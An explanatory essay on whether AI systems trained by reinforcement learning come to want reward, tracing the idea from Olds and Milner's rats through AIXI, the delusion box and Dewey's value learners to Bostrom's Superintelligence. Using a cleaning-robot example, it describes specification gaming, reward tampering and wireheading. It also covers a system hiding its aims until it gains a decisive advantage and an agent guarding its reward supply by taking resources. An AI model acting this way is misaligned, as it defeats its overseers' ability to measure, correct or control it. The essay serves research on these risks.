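# Do trained AI systems want reward? The history of a hypothesis, with Bostrom's Superintelligence as a case

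## What it means to say that an AI wants reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system by scoring its behaviour. The score is a number called the reward, and an algorithm uses it to adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. DeepMind's Go programs learned this way, and AI companies now apply the method to large language models, rewarding them for things like code that passes tests or answers that a second model rates highly. Because reward is so central to the training, much early writing on the dangers of AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), concluded that the trained system would want reward, and that a clever enough system would take control of whatever delivers it. Critics such as Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), reply that reward shapes a system but does not automatically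 become its goal.

In an example close to one of Turner's, a trainer watches a robot clean a living room and presses a button whenever it puts a sweet wrapper in the bin. Each press sends a 1 to the program that trains the robot, and the rest of the time the program records a 0. After some thousands of presses, the robot bins wrappers quickly and reliably. It might want a clean room, or it might want only wrappers in bins, in which case it would ignore a spilt cup of coffee. It might instead want the button pressed, the trainer's good opinion, or the 1 in the program. It may also have only a large stock of habits and nothing that deserves the word "want". The robot would behave the same way in all of these cases, as long as the trainer is watching and presses at the right moments.

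"Want" needs a narrower meaning to be useful here. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) defines a motivation minimally, as a pattern in the system that favours whichever actions the system expects to bring about some result. This describes how the system's outputs depend on its inputs and expectations. It does not imply that the system has feelings, or that the network contains a component an engineer could label "goal". In this sense, the robot wants the button press if its actions depend on what it expects will get the button pressed, and still do when that differs from what will clean the room.

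### The process and its product

The reward is the number, 1 or 0. The grader is whatever assigns it, which is the trainer in this case and may be a test suite or another model elsewhere. The policy is the trained system viewed as a rule that maps situations to actions (strictly, to probabilities of actions). The robot's policy is the computation its network performs to turn camera input into motor commands. Many algorithms also keep a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation in the long run. A robot holding a wrapper over the bin has received no reward yet, but its situation has a high value.

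The training algorithm is distinct from the policy, though people in the field often say "agent" for the two together. The algorithm reads the reward and computes an adjustment from it. The policy may never receive the reward at all; the robot's network takes in camera images, while the 1s and 0s go to a program on the trainer's laptop. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which set out the family of algorithms called REINFORCE, describes the same separation. A network receives an input and produces an output, and only then is an evaluation sent to the network's units, which change their weights in response. Williams describes the learning system's objective as finding the weights that give the highest expected reward. That is a fair description of the search, but it doesn't tell us what the weights compute once the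 search has found them.

The field's vocabulary does little to keep the two apart. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. The environment model, called a Markov decision process, lists the possible states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another and the rewards. The paper also quotes the leading textbook, which describes a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This is harmless as a description of the problem that engineers pose, but as a claim about the agent's psychology it assumes an answer to a question that researchers should investigate.

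### Three ways reward enters an algorithm

How near a system comes to pursuing reward depends partly on where the number goes. In REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, it goes into one formula:

change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The gradient gives the direction to move them so that the action just taken becomes more likely in the same situation. The baseline is a comparison figure, often a running average of past rewards, and the step size keeps each change small.

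Suppose the robot finds a wrapper and can either bin it or roll past. Its network gives each option a score called a logit, and the probability of an option is *e* raised to its logit, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each logit. Both logits start at 0, so each option has a probability of 50%. The robot bins the wrapper and the trainer presses, so the reward is 1; let the baseline be 0 and the step size 0.1. The gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, or 0.5. The gradient with respect to the other logit is the negative of the other action's probability, or −0.5. The logits therefore change by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05 and 0.1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.05, and the probability of binning rises from 50% to about 52.5%. A second press for the same act would raise it to about 54.9%.

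If the robot had rolled past, the reward and the product would both have been 0, and the network would not have changed. With a baseline of 0.5, the factor would have been negative, and the update would have made rolling past less likely.

The number only scales a change to the network. The change slightly strengthens whatever in the network made binning likely. That could be a circuit that detects wrappers and triggers a grab, or a prediction that the trainer will press, if the network already contains such a prediction and acts on it. The formula is the same in both cases, so nobody can infer the robot's motive from the update rule.

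Williams proved that, on average, a REINFORCE update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. Training therefore does move towards more reward locally, but it does so by reinforcing actions that the policy already takes occasionally. For example, a robot that never reaches for the trainer's reward button is never rewarded for reaching.

Temporal-difference learning uses reward to correct a forecast:

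new value = old value + step size × (reward + discount × value of the next situation − old value)

The bracket measures how wrong the old estimate looks one step later. The discount, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. Suppose the step size is 0.5, the discount is 0.9 and all values start at 0. The robot stands at the bin holding a wrapper, drops it in, gets a press, and the episode ends. The value of standing at the bin with a wrapper becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the next run the robot picks up a wrapper across the room and carries it to the bin. It gets no press on arrival, but standing at the bin with a wrapper now has a value of 0.5, so the value of holding a wrapper across the room becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. Over many runs, value spreads backwards along the robot's usual routes.

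A robot that chooses its actions by comparing such values is acting on a forecast of reward, which is closer to pursuing reward than anything in the REINFORCE formula. But the forecast covers situations the robot has been in, or those its network represents similarly. If its gripper has never touched the button, the value of touching it is either a guess based on other objects or the initial value the programmer set.

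Reward-seeking is part of a planning robot's program. The robot uses a model of the world, either learned or supplied by its designers, to predict the results of various courses of action, and then carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. If the model includes the fact that a depressed button produces a 1, the robot can choose to climb the sofa and press the button without ever having tried it. But its choice depends on what the model has learned to predict reward from. In the training data, wrappers landing in the bin and the button going down always happened together, so a predictor based on the bin fits the data as well as one based on the button. The robot will plan to tidy up if it uses the bin-based predictor, but may plan to climb the sofa if it uses the other.

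Model-free methods, such as REINFORCE and basic temporal-difference learning, learn which actions work from past reward alone, while model-based methods plan ahead with a model of the environment. Many systems mix the two, and Abel and colleagues remark that the field struggles to define them precisely. The labels describe the algorithm, so a network trained by a model-free algorithm may still have learned a good deal about the world. A language model, for example, is trained on text about graders and reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

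### Three claims in one sentence

"A system trained by reinforcement learning wants reward" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The statement that an AI wants reward may be a **definitional claim** that the system has reward as its goal simply because of what reinforcement learning is. Checking this claim means reading the definitions and the algorithm, since no experiment bears on it. The claim is true by construction for a planner whose code ranks plans by predicted reward, but it does not follow from the definition for a network trained with REINFORCE.

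People sometimes appeal here to the reward hypothesis, a principle of the field which holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The hypothesis is itself contestable. Abel and colleagues report a proof by Bowling and others that a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences obey five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, so no reward function can express the preferences of a trainer who thinks that a tidy room and an undisturbed cat can't be weighed against each other. Even if the hypothesis held without exception, it would show only that the *trainer's* purpose can be expressed as a reward signal, and we would still have to find out what the robot's purpose is.

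The **optimality claim** is that the policy with the highest possible reward would take control of the reward signal, whether or not training ever finds that policy. This claim is about the environment, so arithmetic can settle it without evidence of what any actual robot has done. If the room yields 20 wrappers an hour, honest cleaning earns at most 20, while a robot that has taken the button and presses it once a second earns 3,600. The claim is therefore true if the robot can reach the button and nobody takes it back. It would be false if the button were behind a locked steel door, or if each session ended before the robot could get to the sofa.

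We can likewise infer little about actual robots from the optimality claim alone, because training stops long before it reaches the best possible policy. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current language models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain cheats that would have increased their reward, because the models never happened to try them.

The third claim, the **learned-motive claim**, is that training may in fact produce a system that pursues reward. This is an empirical question, because the answer depends on the algorithm, the data and what the system had already learned, and it is the hardest of the three claims to test. High reward in training is not evidence of such a motive, since a robot that wants a clean room also earns high reward. Grabbing the button once would be weak evidence, since the movement might be random exploration. Better evidence would be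 a reliable pattern of choices in cases where the candidate goals call for different actions.

Turner uses such a test to define a reward optimiser as a system that gets plenty of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over doing the task without reward. For the robot, the choice would be between a press with no wrapper binned and a binned wrapper with no press. Because the definition concerns only choices, a system can meet it without representing reward internally.

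*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead calls a system reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A robot that had accidentally acquired a fixed habit of hitting the button might meet Turner's definition but not this one. The paper also treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree and context, since a language model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but hardly at all in ordinary conversation.

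Their definition suggests an experiment. An experimenter could convince one copy of the robot that the trainer now presses the button for wrappers left on the floor, and another copy that the trainer still presses it for wrappers in the bin, while both know that the owner wants a clean room. If the first copy starts leaving wrappers on the floor, its tidiness depended on what it believed about the button. Højmark and colleagues do this with language models by training two copies on synthetic documents that describe opposite grader preferences, then measuring how differently the copies behave. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester hopes to see. They also don't rely on the models' written reasoning. An explicit remark about pleasing the grader is evidence, but a model can act on such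 beliefs without writing them down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does.

Neither definition separates a system that wants reward for its own sake (terminally) from one that wants it for some further purpose (instrumentally). A robot might care only about the press. Or it might care about collecting shiny foil, and bin the wrappers because it expects that after a run of missed presses the trainer would retrain it to stop liking foil. The two robots behave alike while the trainer is there, and Højmark and colleagues accept that their measure covers both.

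### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

A robot can collect undeserved presses in several distinct ways. Suppose it learns to tip out the bin when the trainer glances away and then put the same wrappers back one by one, earning a press for each. This is **specification gaming**, which means scoring well through an unintended solution to the task without tampering with the reward mechanism. The button works as designed and the trainer presses it, but the rule "press when a wrapper goes in" doesn't fully capture what the trainer meant.

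**Reward tampering** means changing the mechanism that computes or delivers reward. **Wireheading** means getting reward by acting directly on the reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. A robot can do either or both. If it takes the button and presses it all afternoon, it is wireheading but not tampering, because the mechanism is unchanged. If it edits the laptop's program so that each press counts as ten, then goes on binning wrappers for an approving trainer, it has tampered but is not wireheading, because it still does the task for its inflated reward. Bridging the wires so that the signal stays on permanently is both tampering and wireheading.

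Tampering also shows that "the reward" can refer to several things: the button press, the pulse in the wire, the number the algorithm uses, and perhaps a copy of that number in a log file. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a system that wants the number in the log to be high. If it edits the log, the number used in training doesn't change, so training doesn't strengthen the habit of editing. If it can't edit the log, it does best by earning real reward through the task, and training then strengthens its odd motive along with everything else that led to success.

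None of these acts proves a motive. A policy can find the bin-tipping trick by trial and error and repeat it because it worked, even if nothing in the network represents reward. And a robot that wants only the button press may never have misbehaved, if the button has always been out of reach and cleaning has been the surest way to get the trainer to press it.

### When nobody is grading

The trainer goes away for a week, leaving the robot switched on and the button on the arm of the sofa. A robot that wants a clean room cleans it. A robot made of habits probably cleans too, as long as the room looks much as it did in training, though it may also throw away a train ticket that has fallen on the carpet. A robot that wants the button pressed no longer has a reason to clean, so it may idle or go to the sofa and press the button itself. The foil collector can collect foil, since it no longer has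 any presses to miss.

Højmark and colleagues make the same point about language models. When no grader is present, the approval a reward-seeker was tracking is undefined, so nothing ties its behaviour to what its developers intended. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to satisfy graders who can no longer affect what it cares about. They add that the standard remedy for a system that has learned the wrong goal, training it on a wider range of situations, may fail here. More rooms and more kinds of litter would expose a robot that had only learned to grab red things, but a robot that correctly predicts the trainer's presses will do well in every new room, so training has nothing to penalise. Punishing the bad behaviour directly has a similar weakness, because the robot may learn only that this trainer doesn't reward that trick in this setting.

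A reward-seeker isn't necessarily the worst thing training could produce. Mallen and Shlegeris think systems that pursue reward, or something close to it, are somewhat likely to keep following the incentives around them after deployment. In that respect, they consider these systems easier to control than one with a long-term aim of its own, which they expect would try to gain power. But they also think reward-seekers could behave strangely or overpower people.

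## Before 2014: Theoretical agents that maximise reward by design

Wireheading takes its name from experiments on rats. In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University implanted wires in the septal area of rats' brains and let the rats give themselves a brief pulse of current by stepping on a pedal. They reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that rats kept pressing the pedal for the pulse alone. The rate was comparable to what natural rewards produce, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, and they inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself. Rats whose pedal did nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay where they stood to look out of the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rats whose pedal delivered a pulse stepped on it 200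 times or more in the first hour.

Later accounts exaggerated the original rat experiments. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, wrote that self-stimulation displaced all interest in food, water and sleep and led to an early death. According to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies*, no rats died in the original experiments, and the evidence of self-starvation came from later work, including a study in 1971. The experiments also don't show that an animal presses the lever because it enjoys the result. Most psychologists of the 1980s treated wanting and liking as one thing, but *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how studies of food reward in rats led researchers to separate them.

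Like a robot trained with REINFORCE, a rat has to press the lever once by accident before it can learn anything from the pulse. The agents that theorists later compared to these rats could work out in advance that the lever was worth pressing.

### AIXI

The best known of these agents is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised around 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and a reward *r*. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing the action in cycle *k* in one line, where the bracket after each max or Σ shows what it ranges over:

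aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the agent's environment, and *U* is an idealised computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is everything the agent would perceive, from the first cycle to the last cycle *m*, if *q* were the true environment and the agent took actions a₁ to aₘ. The last sum covers every program whose output matches a given sequence of perceptions. That sequence includes the perceptions the agent has already had, so the sum excludes programs that contradict its experience.

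A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The sum in square brackets is the total reward from now until the last cycle. The alternating max and Σ signs work like the look-ahead in a chess program. The agent averages over what it might perceive next, assumes it will then choose its best action, averages again, and so on to the end. "Arg max" picks the action that begins the best plan.

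Suppose an AIXI robot is cleaning the living room and only two programs fit its experience so far. In the bin program, the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever a wrapper lands in the bin. In the button program, it gets a reward of 1 whenever the button is pressed, which has so far happened only when the trainer saw a wrapper land in the bin. The bin program is 10 bits long and the button program 12, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%. In the time it takes to bin one wrapper, the robot could press the button ten times. Binning the wrapper earns 1 under either program. Pressing the button earns nothing under the bin program and 10 under the button program, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. The robot therefore chooses to press the button, although it has never touched the button before and gives pressing only a 20% chance of working.

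The definitional claim is true of this robot. The formula adds up reward and makes the total as large as possible, and it contains no other goal. There is also no gap between the training algorithm and the policy. AIXI has no adjustable weights for reward to strengthen. It perceives the reward, just as it perceives the camera image, and learns by discarding programs.

As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, when simpler environments get more weight. Other agents can still earn more in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers have built approximations. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes one that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules.

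Hutter and Shane Legg also proposed a definition of intelligence that measures an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, with the same weighting, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent possible by definition. Hutter justified the general approach by saying that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence can be formulated as maximising some reward or utility function. Like the reward hypothesis, this is a claim about what theorists can express in this form.

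In 2012, Hutter also considered whether AIXI, if someone put it in a humanoid robot and let it loose in society, would take drugs, in the sense of hacking its own reward system. He thought it probably wouldn't, because an early death would leave it with little reward in the long run, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for a different analysis. His answer was only a prediction about which action would bring more reward, so a safe way of tampering would change the robot's choice. He also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher as a possible way for it to get more reward. In 2022, he, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne argued that advanced agents would interfere with their reward.

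### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what AIXI-like agents would do if they could safely rewrite their own inputs. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent do this. Each action has two parts, a command to the outside world and a program for the box. The world sends back an observation, the box transforms it as the program specifies, and the agent perceives the result. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. For an AIXI robot, the box could be a clip on the wire that carries the trainer's button presses.

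The reinforcement-learning agent, which values reward, uses the box to give itself the maximum reward in every cycle. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let *p* be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × 1, on the generous assumption that the agent would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box. Using the box is therefore better once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and if *r* is 0.9, by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be sufficiently sure.

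The same problem arises for two agents that have no reward signal. A goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal, but it judges success from its observations alone. Each step of delay halves the value. If real success takes ten steps and three forged observations would look the same, the agent uses the box once it assigns the box a probability above 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which values guessing its next input correctly, uses the box to give itself monotonous input.

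The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It values inputs that rule out hypotheses about its environment. Inputs it wrote itself rule out very little, so it has a reason not to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau argue this only for an ideal version that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

The other three agents fail because their designers defined success in terms of the inputs, which the agent can forge. Reward is one such input. Ring and Orseau call their results statements and arguments because they don't prove all of them rigorously. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Delusion Box*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already raised the basic worry, arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

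A wireheading reinforcement-learning agent could still be dangerous, because it has to forge only the reward part of its input and can still see the world and reason about it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, by contrast, have to blind themselves. Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by storing each agent's code in an environment that can read and overwrite it. In a simple case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets the reward to 0. An optimal reward-maximiser uses the box to keep its reward at 1, so its reward can then fall only if something replaces its code. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent designed purely to survive. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways for an agent to secure a safe place to use its box.

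### Goals about the world

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued three years earlier that a capable system would protect what it values from this kind of corruption. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses the economist's notion of a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A system that maximises a utility function has a reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing the function or corrupting the way it measures utility. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2008) illustrates this with a chess robot that keeps a register of the games it has won. If its utility function is the number in the register, its best plan is to stop playing and increase the number. But if its utility function is about winning games, the robot judges that plan by its current goal, and a future with a huge number in the register and no chess is worth nothing to it.

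Yampolskiy repeats Omohundro's comparison with counterfeit money. Banknotes are supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and a forger gets the notes without producing either. Yampolskiy also retells two incidents involving Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Eurisko gave higher ratings to rules that had contributed to good results. One rule only looked for highly rated rules and listed itself among their proposers, so its own rating rose sharply. On some nights, Eurisko changed its criteria so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then met them by shutting down. Lenat responded by putting the evaluation code where Eurisko couldn't edit it. Yampolskiy doubts that this would work against a superintelligent system.

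Omohundro's argument works only if the system's goal is about the world. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can't supply such a goal, because it can define only agents that maximise the reward they observe. A designer can reward an agent for doing something useful, but the agent will do it only as a means to reward, and will stop if it finds an easier source. Dewey proposed replacing the sum of rewards in an AIXI-like formula with a utility function that scores the whole predicted future. When considering an edit to its own motivation, a reward-maximiser predicts how much reward it would receive afterwards, whereas Dewey's agent uses its present utility function to score the world that would result. If that function values a clean room, an edit that would make the agent content with a filthy one gets a low score.

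Since nobody can write down a utility function that captures everything people care about, Dewey also described agents that learn one. A value learner has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for assigning them probabilities based on its experience. Suppose the cleaning robot finds a train ticket on the carpet. It assigns a 90% probability to a function under which the ticket is litter and binning it is worth 1, and 10% to a function under which the owner needs the ticket and binning it is worth −20. The expected value of binning the ticket is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so the robot leaves it there.

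If a utility function depends only on observations, the agent can still forge the evidence of success, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker does. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, therefore computes utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of the environment from its history of actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs in this mental picture rather than what he currently sees. He would avoid anything that stopped him from keeping the picture accurate.

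In Hibbard's formula, the utility of a history is the average utility of the possible hidden states, weighted by how probable the history makes each one. Suppose a clean room has utility 1 and a dirty room 0. If the robot points its camera at a photograph of a clean room, its history includes that action, so the model can attribute the image to the photograph and the robot gains nothing by forging it. The model might give a 10% probability that the room is clean, making the utility 0.1. If the robot cleans the room instead, the probability might be 95% and the utility 0.95.

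The proposal's drawback is that the designer must write the utility function before knowing what the agent's learned model will contain. Hibbard suggests describing the important objects in advance, with text, images or sounds, and having the agent look for matching structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The approach is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Hibbard supports the claim about self-delusion with two worked examples and no general proof, and concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that everything depends on an accurate model. An inaccurate model can lead to harm without any wireheading, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

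An agent that learns its utility function from people can also increase its utility by changing the people whose values it is supposed to serve. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. He proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accepts that an agent has no direct incentive to delude itself if its utility depends on the inner state of its world. But it shows that an agent still learning which utility function is correct may shift the evidence towards one that is easier to satisfy, and concludes that utility functions over states do not rule out wireheading.

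### How much of the early case for risk rested on reward

By 2012, researchers worried about AI had good arguments that a reward-maximiser would be dangerous or useless, and they had an alternative design. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, chose the alternative. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, they write about a future AI with a utility function over states of affairs, for which they cite Dewey and Hibbard. In a footnote to their first mention of an AI's "goal system", they write that they "do not have in mind today's reinforcement learning agents", whose only goal, they say, is to maximise expected reward. Citing Dewey again, along with Ring and Orseau, they warn that such an agent may wirehead. They add that it may never become superintelligent, because it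 doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

The rest of the chapter supports this. It centres on a literal-minded genie with enormous power that enforces whatever moral theory it receives. A machine told to maximise pleasure fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. A machine told to minimise suffering painlessly kills everyone, and a machine told to satisfy human desires rewires people to want only to lie on the ground. Reward signals appear in one example, in which the designers define pleasure as anything that works as a reward signal and the machine mass-produces minds with the signal turned up. Even there, the machine maximises the reward of others, so the chapter's argument does not depend on any AI wanting its own reward.

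The same is true of Omohundro's chess robot. It resists being switched off, copies itself and takes resources because doing so helps it play more chess. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky's 2001 design document, treats wireheading as one of several kinds of failure, alongside non-malicious mistakes and subgoals that override the goals they were meant to serve. Reward-maximisers did appear in some of the disaster scenarios. Yampolskiy lists a machine that kills people to protect its reward channel, which he credits to Yudkowsky, and a machine that turns the universe into memory to store an ever larger number. But he also describes a widespread opinion that advanced self-improving machines would choose not to wirehead, and he wrote his survey partly to dispute it.

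The reward-maximiser was therefore a side case in these writings, and often an example of how not to build an AI. Still, Hutter, Dewey, and Ring and Orseau meant literally that their agents had reward as a goal, and this was true of the agents they had defined. Muehlhauser and Helm applied the same description more loosely to "today's" reinforcement learners, which in 2012 included networks trained with methods like REINFORCE that need not have reward as a goal. Their reason for dismissing such agents as a route to superintelligence also doesn't hold for every reward-maximiser, since Ring and Orseau had given theirs access to its own code and found that it would guard that code.

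### From defined agents to trained ones

The results about AIXI and the delusion box concern agents that compare expected rewards by definition, which a trained network may not do. The program that approximated AIXI on Pac-Man looked ahead for the moves with the highest predicted reward. A network trained with REINFORCE might reach the same score by learning many reactions to ghosts and corridors, and it would have no tendency to seek out a delusion box unless it had tried one.

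The papers from this period don't study what training produces, so they leave open whether a trained network would end up planning for reward. By 2007, however, Yudkowsky had already pointed out that evolution optimised for one thing and produced minds that want other things.

Dewey's and Hibbard's remedies have the same limitation, because they assume a designer who can replace the sum of rewards in Hutter's formula with a utility function. The trainer in the living room can't write either one into the robot's network, and can only decide when to press the button.

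## 2014: What Superintelligence says about reward, and whether it was wrong

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these theoretical agents to a much wider readership in 2014. Bostrom asks what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people, and how anyone could control them. He discusses reward mainly in two chapters. In chapter 8 he supposes that a superintelligent AI has reward as its goal, and works out what it would do. In chapter 12 he considers reinforcement learning as a way of giving an AI good values and rejects it, because he thinks the AI would end up with reward as its goal, whatever its trainers were trying to teach it. The reasoning in chapter 8 holds up well. Ten years later Turner called the claim in chapter 12 nonsense, and he was right that it is false as a general statement about reinforcement learning.

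### A goal the programmers chose

Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI achieves its goal as literally stated, but in a way its programmers never intended. He considers several goals a programmer might try. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the goal forbids interfering with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres, and if the goal is to avoid a guilty conscience, it removes the part of itself that produces guilt. The last goal is "Maximize the time-discounted integral of your future reward signal", which means the sum of all future reward, with later reward counting for less. The AI seizes the mechanism that delivers its reward and holds the signal at its maximum.

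While such an AI is weak, it gets the most reward by pleasing its trainer, so the arrangement seems to work. It fails when the AI gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to take control of the world. An AI that foresaw gaining this advantage would have a reason to hide its plans until then. In the living-room example, a robot that wants button presses would keep putting wrappers in the bin as long as the trainer could take the button back.

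Bostrom writes about what happens "if the AI is motivated to seek reward", just as he writes about what happens if it wants people to smile. The motive is a supposition, and he doesn't argue in chapter 8 that training would produce it. His conclusion follows from the optimality claim if the agent wants reward and is clever enough to find the best way of getting it.

Bostrom goes further when he introduces the reward example, saying that the goal is easy to specify in code because reinforcement-learning algorithms are in routine use. But programmers use these algorithms, such as REINFORCE, to specify how to calculate the reward and how to adjust the network, not what the network should pursue.

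Bostrom thinks a wireheading AI could still be dangerous, because it would have a reason to protect its supply of reward for as long as it could. Suppose a system has fixed its reward at 1 a day and values each day's reward 0.1% less than the previous day's. If nothing can interrupt the signal, its future is worth 1,000. If there is a 0.1% chance each day that someone will cut the signal off for good, its future is worth about 500. Halving that chance raises the value to about 667, and halving it again raises it to about 800. Each further precaution adds less value but still adds some, and by assumption the system has no other use for its resources. It would therefore keep building defences, backups and computers to look for further dangers. Bostrom thinks it could end up converting much of the reachable universe into such equipment, an outcome he calls infrastructure profusion.

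Ring and Orseau had reached a similar conclusion about their mortal agent, and Bostrom cites them. He concedes in an endnote that some systems might safely disable themselves if they discovered wireheading, but thinks this could easily go wrong. The argument also depends on how far into the future the system's goal extends. A system that wants only the reward for a task ending in ten minutes has little to defend and little time to build anything.

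Early readers argued about whether anyone would design such a mind. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), an online reading group's post on this part of the book, drew a long complaint that no sensible designer would build a mind around a single objective. The commenter wrote that people have many goals and settle for answers that are good enough. Another reader replied that human minds are messy because natural selection produced them, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could simply give it one utility function. Both assumed, as Bostrom does in chapter 8, that a designer decides what the mind wants.

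### Why Bostrom rejected reinforcement learning

Chapter 12 is about what Bostrom calls the value-loading problem, which is how to get a value into an artificial agent so that the agent pursues it for its own sake. Programmers can't just type in "happiness", because they would have to define the word in terms of basic operations on a computer's memory. Bostrom surveys eight approaches or partial approaches. This kind of direct coding is the first, and reinforcement learning is the third. Reinforcement learning gets about a page (188–189 in the first edition), plus a passage in a technical box, an endnote and a row in a summary table.

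Bostrom first describes reinforcement learning as the study of "techniques whereby agents can learn to maximize some notion of cumulative reward". This is the standard description of the problem engineers set, and on its own it implies nothing about what a trained system wants.

He then explains that the learning algorithm often works by gradually building an evaluation function, which assigns values to situations or actions. His example is a program that learns backgammon by improving its evaluation of board positions. The best-known program of this kind is Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, which learned by temporal-difference updates from a reward that arrived only at the end of each game. To choose a move, such a program scores the position that each legal move would lead to and picks the move with the highest score. If three moves lead to positions scored at 0.48, 0.55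 and 0.51, where each number estimates the chance of winning, it plays the second.

This program comes to prefer some positions to others, but Bostrom says that it learns "not new final values but increasingly accurate estimates of the instrumental values" of positions and moves. A strong position is worth having because it tends to lead to a win, and a win is worth having because it brings reward. This correctly describes what the program estimates, but it doesn't follow that the program wants reward and treats strong positions as a means to it. The finished program consists of the estimates and a rule for picking the highest, so it will play exactly as before if training stops and no reward ever arrives again.

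Bostrom next claims that "insofar as" a reinforcement-learning agent has a final goal, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward", however much the agent learns about how to get reward. This is the definitional claim, and the rest of the argument depends on it. The qualification allows for a robot that has only habits and no final goal, but not for one that has learned to want a clean room.

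He adds that reward consists of "specially designated percepts received from the environment". This is true of AIXI but not of the living-room robot, whose network never receives the reward.

Bostrom concludes that "the wireheading syndrome remains a likely outcome in any reinforcement agent" whose model of the world is good enough to suggest the idea. This is a prediction about real systems, so it is a version of the learned-motive claim, but Bostrom does not examine what training produces in the passage. He combines the definitional claim that the agent's goal is reward with the optimality claim that seizing the signal would serve that goal better than doing the task. If the agent wants something other than reward, the optimality claim gives no reason to expect it to seize the signal.

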